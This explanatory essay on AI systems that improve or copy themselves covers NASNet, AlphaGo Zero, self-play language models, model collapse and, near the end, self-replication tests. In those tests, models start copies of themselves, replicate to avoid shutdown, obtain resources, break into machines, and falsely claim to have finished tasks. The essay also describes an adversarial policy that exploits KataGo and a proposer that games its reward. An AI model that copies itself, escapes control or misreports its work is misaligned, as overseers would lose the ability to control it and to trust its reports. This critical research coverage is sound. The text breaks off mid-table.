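In May 2017 Google announced AutoML, a project in which one neural network proposed designs for others. Its best-known product was NASNet, which recognised objects in photographs about as accurately as the best human-designed network. The technique behind it, neural architecture search, automates the choice of a network's architecture, which is one part of an AI engineer's job.

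A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what calculation each layer performs and how the layers connect. It doesn't specify the weights, which the network learns during training. Engineers had found good architectures through years of trial and error. Le and Zoph (2017) introduced AutoML to the public in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* and estimated that a typical ten-layer network has about ten billion possible designs.

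### One round of the search

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, had already described the method. A small network called the controller outputs a design as a list of choices. For each layer of an image classifier, it selects the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64) and their height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7 each). Filters are small windows that slide across the image and respond to patterns such as edges. These options give 64 combinations per layer, so a 15-layer network could take more than 10²⁷ forms. The controller also selects which earlier layers feed into each later one, which increases the number further.

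Ordinary software then builds the network, which the researchers called a "child", and trains it on 45,000 labelled photographs. Its accuracy on another 5,000 determines the reward. The controller's weights then change so that it becomes more likely to repeat the choices behind good results. This is reinforcement learning, which also trained Facebook's bargaining chatbots. In symbols, the controller's weights θ move in the direction given by the average, over a batch of children, of

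(R − b) ∇θ log P(design).

Here R is a child's reward and b is a running average of earlier rewards. The rest of the expression is the direction in which a small change in θ makes that child's design more probable. The controller therefore becomes more likely to produce that design again if the child's reward was above the average, and less likely if it was below.

Suppose the controller chooses only the width of the filters in the first layer and gives each of the four widths a 25% chance. It proposes two designs. The reward is accuracy cubed, as in Zoph and Le's experiment, because cubing exaggerates the differences between good scores. Earlier rewards average 0.60.

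| Child | Filter width | Accuracy | Reward (R) | R − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 90% | 0.729 | +0.129 |
| B | 7 | 80% | 0.512 | −0.088 |

If the controller stores one adjustable number per width, converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula and takes a step of size 1, the chance of width 3 rises to 26.5% and that of width 7 falls to 23.8%. The two untried widths end up just below 25%. One round changes very little, and a real controller makes dozens of linked choices, so the search needs many child networks. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 of them, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training neural networks.

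### From small pictures to large ones

The child networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats and ships. ImageNet was a much harder test, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Google's researchers wanted to compete on ImageNet, but training thousands of child networks on it would have taken many months, according to their announcement, *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017).

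Their solution was to search for a reusable building block instead of a whole network. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues fixed the overall plan by hand as a stack of repeated "cells", and the controller designed only two kinds of cell. A normal cell outputs a grid the same size as its input, while a reduction cell halves the grid's height and width. Each cell contained five blocks. For each block, the controller chose two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way of combining the results. It chose the operations from a list of 13 that the researchers had picked because they were common in earlier work on image recognition.

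A cell of this kind works on a grid of any size, so engineers can stack more copies for larger pictures. The search briefly trained 20,000 child networks, then the researchers fully trained the best 250 and picked the winner. To move it to ImageNet, they kept the wiring of the two cells, chose how many copies to stack and how many filters to use, and trained all the weights from scratch instead of reusing those of the small network.

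The search used 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, which would take a single GPU about five and a half years. Zoph and colleagues put the 2016 search at 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days, although *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives its length as two weeks.

| Test | Machine-designed network | Best human-designed network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2016 (error) | 3.65% | 3.46% |
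| CIFAR-10, 2017 (error) | 2.40% | 2.56% |
| ImageNet (accuracy) | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet, small networks for phones (accuracy) | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| COCO, finding objects in a picture (average precision) | 43.1% | 39.1% |

People helped to produce these strong results. The 2016 network had an error rate of 4.47% until the researchers added 40 filters to every layer, which cut it to 3.65%. In 2017 they invented ScheduledDropPath, a training technique that randomly switches off more and more of a network's connections as training goes on. They reported that it significantly improved NASNet's accuracy, so the scores reflect the researchers' skill in training as well as the network's design.

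On ImageNet, NASNet beat the best published result by 1.2 percentage points. It tied with SENet, a human-designed network that its creators had posted online but not yet formally published. NASNet needed 44% less calculation per image than SENet.

### The "AI child" in the press

Google itself supplied much of the family imagery. Le and Zoph's post called any network the controller proposed a "child". ScienceAlert (2017) reported that at Google's developer conference the same week, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked the audience to think of the candidates as "little baby neural nets". Futurism's *Google's AutoML* (2017) says he also repeated his team's joke about having achieved "AI inception". But some of the early coverage was sober. MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence* described AutoML as automating one of the trickiest parts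 of designing machine-learning software.

The tone changed after Google announced NASNet in November. Alphr's *Google's AI builds its own AI child* called NASNet "better than anything humans have made" in its headline, and joked about future historians hiding from their robot masters before conceding that NASNet could only recognise images. The Independent suggested that the achievement could trigger fears about what else AI might create without human involvement. A Futurism article claimed that NASNet had "outperformed all of its human-made counterparts". ScienceAlert republished the article, as did the World Economic Forum under the title *This Google AI created a 'child' AI to help it solve problems*.

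The tie with SENet, which Google's announcement had acknowledged, contradicts that claim. Like the journalists, Zoph and colleagues overstated the result. They concluded their technical paper by claiming that NASNet was more accurate than every human-designed model "in all cases", although their table shows SENet with the same score.

Futurism's article also said that NASNet recognised objects in live video, but the researchers had tested it on still pictures. It called the system "4 percent more efficient", when the four points were a gain in accuracy on COCO. CIO Dive reported 82% accuracy for AutoML's systems against 39% for human-designed ones. It probably mixed up two tests, because 82% matches NASNet's score on ImageNet and 39% matches the best human-designed system's score on COCO.

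Each child network that AutoML designed was new and learned from labelled photographs by a standard procedure. The search then moved on to other designs, and only the controller improved from round to round. Futurism wrongly described AutoML as improving its child thousands of times, and The Independent wrongly wrote that the original AI had trained its creation. This subtler mistake did more to make the story sound like parenthood. Alphr and Futurism both worried that a parent AI might pass its biases on to its child. The controller passed on only a wiring plan, so any bias in NASNet's answers would have come mainly from the photographs and labels that people gave it.

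Tech Monitor opened with a comparison to *Blade Runner 2049*, but its article was more careful than most coverage. It reported the tie and warned that the process involved far more human labour than the word "automation" suggested.

### What people supplied, and what the search added

People supplied the 13 operations, the rule for combining them into cells and the plan for stacking the cells. They collected and labelled the photographs, chose accuracy as the goal and wrote the test that measured it. They also built the controller and the procedure that trained it. A related Google system replaced the controller with simulated evolution. Google's post about that system, *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures* (2018), acknowledges that the researchers took part by providing sophisticated building blocks and a good starting point.

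To measure what the controller contributed, Zoph and colleagues compared it with random search, which picks designs at random from the same set of possibilities, trains them and keeps the best. After a short training on CIFAR-10, the controller's best design was more than one percentage point more accurate than the best random one. But random search came closer to the controller than it had in 2016, and the researchers concluded that they had constructed the set of possible designs so well that even random choices did reasonably well.

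Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, suspected that researchers had given random search too little chance to succeed. One earlier comparison had tried only one random design, and another had tried 24. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing power as its rivals and added two known ways to save time. The first abandons unpromising designs early. The second, weight sharing, trains one set of weights for all the candidate designs, so researchers can compare them without training each from scratch.

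Random search with early stopping alone tried more than 700 designs and reached an average error of 3.03% on CIFAR-10. With weight sharing, it reached 2.85%. DARTS, a leading search method that chose from the same menu, had a published error of 2.76%. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their own search five more times, the average over all six runs was 2.92%, so luck alone could shift the result by about as much as the gap between the methods. In a text-prediction test, random search did slightly better than DARTS in one run and slightly worse in another.

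Google's controller may still have been useful. Li and Talwalkar did not search NASNet's menu, and in their comparison NASNet had the lower error, 2.65%, but it used roughly 200 times as much computing. Still, their result weakens the claim that such searches succeed because the machine designer is clever. If people fill a menu with good parts, a computer picking at random can find a combination almost as good as one found by a sophisticated search.

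### AutoML-Zero

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) left more to the search in *AutoML-Zero*. They replaced ready-made layers with 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by high school, such as multiplication and the sine function, and deliberately left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts. Each candidate was a short program in three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from the right answer. All three parts started empty.

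The search picked ten programs at random from a population, copied the best of the ten and usually made a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction. It then added the new program to the population and removed the oldest one. It did not use a controller network. Each processor core could test thousands of programs a second because the tasks were tiny.

Random search did badly here. Even on the simple task of fitting a linear relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat the standard method, even though the researchers had simplified the search to make any success possible. Evolution was five times as efficient on that task, and its lead grew as the tasks became harder. The contrast with Li and Talwalkar's result makes sense, because a good search method matters more when good solutions are rare, and in the earlier searches people had made them common.

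In one experiment, evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. The researchers had helped by restricting the operations to those that a simple neural network needs. In a less restricted experiment, the best evolved program distinguished between pairs of image classes with 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for a simple human-designed network. Its evolved techniques included some that researchers already knew, such as a form of weight averaging. When training data were scarce, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way of adding random noise, which can stop a program from memorising its few examples, compared with none of 30 runs that had ten times as much data.

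The programs remained far simpler than NASNet and could not express convolution, the sliding-filter calculation that image classifiers of the time relied on. People still chose the tasks and the score, and they had to analyse the winning code by hand before they could adjust it properly for new tasks. Real and colleagues also note that some older projects had searched for programs that improve themselves, a requirement they themselves dropped. Their evolutionary procedure was no better at finding programs at the end of a run than at the start.

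### Automated design since then

Real and colleagues note that within two years, the number of GPUs needed for comparable architecture searches fell from hundreds to one. Google turned AutoML into a cloud service for businesses without machine-learning expertise, as 9to5Google reported in *Google's Cloud AutoML service handles all the heavy work*. By 2023, the survey could draw on 1,000 papers, and it associated reinforcement learning mainly with the field's early days.

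Human researchers at Google designed the transformer, the architecture that mattered most for later AI, and introduced it in the same year as NASNet. ChatGPT is based on the transformer. More recent systems such as AlphaEvolve use a language model to rewrite programs, so they can make changes that no one listed in advance.

### Why the loop did not close

AutoML designed separate models, while people set the goal and wrote the test that judged each child model. Within a single search, gains helped produce further gains, because the controller's later proposals were better than its early ones. But the finished child could only process images. It could not design a controller or any other network, so it could not carry out the next round of improvement. By Sunehag's test, the step from controller to child therefore shows no recursive gain.

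In one of the 2016 experiments, Zoph and Le used their method to design a recurrent cell, a component for networks that handle sequences such as text. The new cell predicted text better than the standard one, the LSTM. The controller that designed it was itself an LSTM, so the new cell could potentially have replaced the controller's own cells. Yet the controller that designed NASNet the following year was still an LSTM. Even if engineers had installed the new cell, its advantage in predicting text might not have made the controller any better at designing networks.

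Having the system design new controllers directly would have taken an enormous amount of computation, because the researchers would have had to run a whole search with each candidate controller to score it. If each search took 2,000 GPU-days, testing 20,000 candidates would have taken 40 million GPU-days, or about 220 years on the 500 GPUs that Google used.

NASNet could help to locate objects as well as name them, but only after engineers had put it into a human-designed detection system and retrained the whole system. The search method was more versatile than anything it produced. One search yielded image classifiers and another yielded a component for predicting text, but people had to supply a new menu of options, new data and a new score for each new kind of task.

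## AlphaGo Zero, 2017: a system that taught itself and stayed narrow

In October 2017, Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It learned by self-play, meaning all its training data came from games against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. Unlike AutoML's image classifiers, which could not design anything, each version of AlphaGo Zero produced the training data for the next.

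### How one version trains the next

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, combines a neural network with a search program. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for every possible move and a number between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win) that estimates the result. The researchers started the network with random weights, so its first moves were random.

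The search looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not examined yet. The network then estimates who is winning there, and the search adds this estimate to the average for every move on the way. At each step it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

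Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves to which the network gives a high probability, but abandons them if their average results are poor.

The share of simulations that each move received becomes a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than the network's own set, p. Once the game is over, the program also knows the result, z. Training changes the weights to reduce

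(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where v is the network's estimate of the result. (A further term discourages very large weights.) The first part pushes the network to predict winners, and the second pushes it to propose the moves that the search preferred.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The search runs 320 simulations (20%) on A, 1,120 (70%) on B and 160 (10%) on C, because B leads to better positions a few moves later. If training makes the network's probabilities match these shares exactly, the second part of the formula falls from 1.14 to 0.80, its lowest possible value. The next search then starts with B and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

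A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from. If the original random network had kept guiding the search, the training data would have stayed at a beginner's level. The program also tested each candidate network in 400 games against the best one so far. A candidate took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of its test games.

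### Results and the flattening curve

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours the program was capturing stones greedily, as human beginners do, and after 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player 200 points ahead wins about 75% of the time.

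| Program | Learned from human games | Rating | Match against AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | Yes | 3,144 | None reported |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | Yes | 3,739 | Lost 100–0 to the three-day version |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Yes | 4,858 | Lost 89–11 to the 40-day version |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 | |

AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. To see whether human examples would have helped, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

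*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) includes the rating curve for the 40-day run, which climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The smaller program had gone from random play to AlphaGo Lee's level in a day and a half, whereas 40 days of training took the larger one only about 1,450 rating points beyond that level.

The network's size may be one reason for the slowdown. Without search, the finished network had a rating of 3,055, more than 2,100 points below the full program. The search was still finding much better moves than the network proposed, but a network of fixed size can reproduce only so much of what a search finds. The second run reached a higher level with a larger network, but it also trained about thirteen times as long, so the network's size may not explain the improvement. Go is also a finite game, so perfect play exists and no program can improve on it, though nobody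 knows how close AlphaGo Zero came.

### What the rules of Go supplied

AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second during its first run, always against an opponent of its own strength. It could do so because a short program can hold the rules of Go and calculate the result of any move perfectly. Those rules also end every game within 722 moves and determine the winner without error. A drug company trying to learn this way would have to wait years for each result and might still misread it.

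People supplied those rules, the goal of winning and the design of the network. The design strongly affected playing strength. When the researchers trained different networks on the same games, a newer type of layer added over 600 rating points, and merging two networks into one added roughly another 600. Self-play could not have made either improvement, because it changed only the weights.

### AlphaZero: one method, three separate players

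In December 2017 the same group extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the new program, AlphaZero. It overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, and the leading shogi program, Elmo, in less than two. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 specialised chips were generating the games. Over nine hours, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself.

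In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It beat Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with 2 draws, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but its network directed the search to more promising ones.

Earlier chess programs depended on knowledge that experts had written into them over decades, and none of it would have helped with Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program could be both general and strong. This is a fair description of the method, but the researchers trained a separate network for each game. The chess network takes in an 8-by-8 board and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network takes in a 19-by-19 board and chooses among 362, so the chess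 network could not even take a Go position as input. All three games also have fixed rules, two players, no hidden information and an undisputed result, so success at them is little evidence of ability at tasks without these features.

### The weakness of KataGo

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, but programmers built similar systems. The strongest one available to the public was KataGo, which also learned by self-play and far surpassed human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. In ordinary self-play both sides learn, but KataGo stayed fixed while this opponent learned to exploit it. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the opponent won more than 97% of games when KataGo was set to play at a superhuman level.

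The opponent played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. More search time helped only a little. Even with ten million simulations per move, KataGo lost 72% of a 50-game sample.

People can also use the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversarial program's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

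KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from such positions. KataGo learned to beat the original opponent, but further training brought the opponent back to a 47% win rate. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others. One alternated, over nine rounds, between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. A new attacker then won 81% of games against the resulting version of KataGo, with less than 5% of its computing power. The other defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, which was also vulnerable.

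Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never reach the positions it misjudges. Every practice game was scored correctly, but too few of the millions of games reached such positions. In Go, this gap can lose a game, but it would matter more in a system whose makers trusted its average performance.

### Absolute Zero: self-play for language models

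A language model has no obvious equivalent of winning a game. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used computer programs as a substitute, because running a program shows what it does. In their system, one language model is both the proposer, which invents small programming problems, and the solver, which tries to answer them.

Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The software runs every proposed program twice to make sure it works and gives the same result each time, then uses Python, a programming language, to check the solver's answers.

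The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. If the solver succeeds in two attempts out of eight, the proposer earns 0.75. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards for problems that the solver rarely gets right, whether or not it learns anything from them, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty.

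The researchers supplied no practice problems except one program that returns its input unchanged. But the name "Absolute Zero" is somewhat misleading, because they started with Qwen2.5, a family of models already trained on a vast amount of human writing and code.

| Starting model | Average on code tests | Average on maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 to 61.6 (+5.0) | 23.9 to 39.1 (+15.2) |
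| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 to 63.6 (+3.6) | 20.2 to 43.0 (+22.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 to 31.6 (+3.1) | 3.4 to 6.8 (+3.4) |

The model practised only on code, yet the Qwen versions improved more in mathematics than in coding. By comparison, models trained on programming problems written by people gained 0.65 points in mathematics on average. This transfer, which AlphaGo Zero never showed, is the strongest evidence in this case that self-play can improve skills other than the one practised.

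But some of the gain may have come from drawing out knowledge the models already had. Qwen's own general-purpose version of the 7B model, which did not go through this training, averaged 37.0 in mathematics, only about two points below the best 7B result from Absolute Zero. The small gain for Llama, another company's model, also fits this explanation. Another 7B model, trained on 57,000 human-selected examples, reached 41.6. Code and mathematics are also closely related, since both demand exact reasoning and have answers that can be checked. The tests did not measure whether the model became a better translator or adviser.

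### Why self-set problems stop helping

By 2026 many systems had built on this idea. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several, including R-Zero, which generates mathematics questions, and SPICE, which draws questions and answers from documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applied self-play to models that search for information, and these models matched or beat some systems trained on human examples. The paper left the problem of performance plateaus to future work.

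Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that self-play typically plateaus. R-Zero's performance peaked early and then declined, and the part of Absolute Zero that proposes problems tended to produce trivial ones. They point out that every problem, answer and judgement comes from the same pre-trained weights. Practice can make the knowledge in those weights easier to use, but the system eventually has nothing useful left to practise on unless it gets new information from outside. They also recommend enlarging the model as it learns.

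Some systems have the opposite problem. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that over long runs the proposer learns to exploit its reward by inventing artificially complicated problems that do not help the solver, as one would expect from a formula that gives the highest reward for near-failure. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, try to prevent this by measuring how varied the invented theorems are. However, *R-Diverse* (2026) shows that questions can look different and still require almost identical reasoning. Its method kept improving a model for five rounds by comparing the skills involved instead of the wording, whereas R-Zero collapsed.

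*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* addresses this problem by having the model judge whether each problem it invents would help with a harder one that it cannot yet solve. The model worked on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion weights solved more problems than one with 671 billion. However, the small model had practised at length towards these particular problems, while the large one had four attempts at each. Long self-play can evidently make a small model very good at a speciality in which answers can be checked.

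### Training on output that nobody checks

AlphaGo Zero became stronger by learning only from its own games, but language models that learn from their own unchecked text can get worse, a process known as model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024 by training models repeatedly on the output of earlier ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

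When models train on text written by earlier models, rare things disappear first. If one text in a thousand mentions a certain bird, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance (0.999 to the thousandth power) that none of the 1,000 texts it writes for its successor will mention the bird. A successor trained only on those texts will learn nothing about it, and neither will any later model in the chain. In Go, by contrast, each game adds new information, because the rules determine who won.

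*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) later found that models did not collapse when researchers added synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulating synthetic text can still leave a model worse than one trained on the real data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

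Some self-play systems fall between these extremes. Agent0, another successor of Absolute Zero, attempts each problem several times and treats the majority answer as correct. This works when the majority is right, but if the model usually makes the same mistake, training reinforces that mistake.

### How recursive the improvement was

AlphaGo Zero altered its own weights, but people set the goal and wrote the rules for judging the result. It meets the first of Sunehag's two conditions for recursive gain, because a different network would have produced different games and therefore a different successor. The second condition requires each version to be better at making improvements than the last. Elo ratings can test this, because a 55% win rate over the previous version is worth about 35 points at any level of play. The rating curve flattened, which means that each further 35 points took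 more games than the last. Some early steps may have met the condition, since the first, almost random games can't have taught the network much. The later steps failed it, like those of Project C, so progress slowed even though each network helped produce the next.

It is harder to say whether Absolute Zero passes. Its two roles share the same weights, so training it to solve problems might also make it better at setting them. But Liu and colleagues consider it unclear whether this happens reliably, and the drift towards useless problems suggests that it often does not.

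The two systems differ most in breadth. After 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero could still only play Go, though far better than when it started. Absolute Zero's models could already write, program and do some mathematics before self-play began, because they had been trained on human text. Self-play then improved their programming and mathematics.

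## Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves, 2024 to 2026

Since late 2024, researchers have been testing whether a language model can start a second working copy of itself that is no better than the original. This differs from what AlphaGo Zero did, which was to become much stronger without ever copying itself. Several language models have succeeded, but in controlled environments where much of what they needed was already available or the defences were weak.

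### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The theory behind these tests comes from five lectures that John von Neumann gave at the University of Illinois in 1949. They appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, edited by Arthur Burks. Von Neumann noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, as when a lathe makes a table leg. Quotewise's *John von Neumann* quotes his impression that a maker is "necessarily more complicated" than what it makes. Living things contradict this, because animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced complicated species from simple ones.

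His design for a machine that could do the same has three working parts and a description. The constructor, A, builds any machine whose description it receives, as long as it has the materials. The copier, B, duplicates a description without acting on it. The controller, C, makes A build the new machine and B copy the description, then puts the copy into the new machine. If φ(X) is the description of a machine X, and the arrow means "builds", self-reproduction is

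A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → A + B + C + φ(A + B + C).

Without the copier, the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. Living cells also use their description in two ways: they follow the instructions in DNA to build proteins, and they copy the DNA for the next cell.

With a longer description, the same three parts can build something more complicated than themselves. If D is any extra machine, then

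A + B + C + φ(A + B + C + D) → A + B + C + D + φ(A + B + C + D).

The offspring has a part that its parent lacked and can pass it on. Offspring also inherit random changes to the description of D, because the copier duplicates whatever the description contains. WordDisk's *Von Neumann universal constructor* explains that descriptions can accumulate mutations this way, and more complex machines can evolve.

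Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can only make simpler machines, while those above it can have descendants as complex as themselves or more so. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later gave a mathematical proof of a similar result, in which only an entity that meets the threshold can avoid decline from one generation to the next. But crossing the threshold only makes growth in complexity possible. Somebody still has to write the description of D, or random changes have to produce it, and most random changes do harm.

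A copy alone is therefore weak evidence of anything von Neumann cared about. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he considered self-replication trivial because crystals do it without growing more complex. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, also distinguishes machines that merely reproduce from machines that evolve as they reproduce. A language model that copies itself is the first kind. Its weights and agent code are files that any suitable computer can duplicate exactly and then run, so the computer acts as both copier and constructor. The files don't change during copying, and the copy has no D.

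### The Fudan University study

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that two fairly ordinary models could already copy themselves. They used Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, both of which anyone can download. OpenAI's o1 would not have been suitable because its weights stay on OpenAI's servers, so a copy of the agent code would stop working if OpenAI switched those servers off.

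Each model had agent code that let it run commands on a computer, and the researchers told it to replicate itself there. A trial counted as a success if, without human help, a second system with the same functions ended up running separately from the first. In ten trials each, Qwen succeeded nine times and Llama five times, and neither model refused. In three trials, Llama did not identify what a copy of itself would need. For example, it overlooked that the agent code needs a running language model to work. In another failed trial, the system shut down its own model while trying to clear an obstacle.

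Even one success shows that a model can do the task, but ten trials are too few to estimate precisely how often it will succeed. Llama's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Pan and colleagues suggest that Qwen did better because it checked more often what its programs were doing. They may be right, but with so few trials, a gap this wide would appear about one time in seven even if the two models were equally good.

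The "red line" in the title refers to international statements and company policies that list self-replication among the things AI must not be able to do. OpenAI and Google had tested their own leading models and reported that they had not reached that line. The Fudan researchers concluded that weaker models had already crossed it, and warned that AI systems might take control of more devices, "form an AI species" and collude against people.

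Pan and colleagues gave the model most of what a runaway system would have to obtain for itself. The weights and code were in the folder where the model started work. It had permission to run commands on a machine with eight powerful chips, which could hold two copies at once, and nobody tried to stop it. The model still had to work out how its own system fitted together, start the parts and fix whatever went wrong, which sometimes took more than 30 steps. This was impressive computer administration for a 2024 model, but it is a long way from earning money and renting computers without being noticed. The researchers left that more advanced scenario to later work.

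In the test of avoiding shutdown, the researchers played the part of a malicious person and added code that detected a shutdown signal and told the model to replicate before it was switched off, which it did. Someone could evidently build a system that behaves this way, but the test gives no reason to think that either model wanted to survive.

In March 2025 the group defended its approach in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The group argued that other evaluations tested only separate parts of the task, and that its own was the first to test replication from beginning to end. Testing the whole task is an advantage because a system can have every necessary skill and still fail to combine them. But a complete run under easy conditions does not show whether the system could do any of the harder parts.

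### RepliBench and the harder parts

In April 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, published *RepliBench*, which has 20 families of tasks covering four abilities that a model would need to spread across the internet on its own. The institute tested seven leading models in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

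| Ability | What the model has to do | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled environment | Struggled against more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing power | Good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency; some success at persuading simulated people to pay; failed every identity check |
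| Replicating onto computers | Get a copy running on new machines | Weak |
| Persistence | Keep access to those machines and stay out of human control | Weak |

The Fudan trials mainly tested whether a model could get a copy of itself running, under about the easiest conditions possible. The weights were already available, the model did not have to pay for computers, and no one was trying to shut down the copy.

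The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. These scores are generous because they count a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds at a task only 7% of the time would pass it about half the time. This is a sensible way to look for early signs of a dangerous ability, but outside a laboratory, a failed attempt might alert people responsible for stopping the next one.

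The models may also have been more capable than the results suggest. Some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or gave up early despite instructions to continue. Some noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on, and others skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. AISI also expected failures at identity checks to become less common, because image generators had improved since the tests.

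A model that cannot do every part probably cannot replicate on its own, but AISI did not claim that a model that can do every part can necessarily replicate. It would have to complete the parts in sequence, and a failure at any stage could stop it. If a model had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four about 13% of the time.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked results on 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60%. These two were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages of setting up a copy and keeping it running. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because its tasks were simplified and a real system would also have to avoid detection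 throughout.

AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. Its scores measure what models can do when someone gives them the task. In April it had suggested that a lack of ability, more than a lack of motive, might be holding models back, based on experiments in which models tried to get their weights out of human control. But the researchers in those experiments had given the models a goal that made escape useful, or had set up training that conflicted with the models' existing values. How often a model would try without such a set-up is still unclear.

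### Results from 2026

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported a harder test than Fudan's. A model had to break into another computer on a test network and start a working copy there, which could then try to spread further. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes this as AI models copying themselves. But tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*, a Croatian report, explains that GPT and Claude installed Alibaba's Qwen instead because their own weights are not public, so the best result does not show a model copying itself.

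| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
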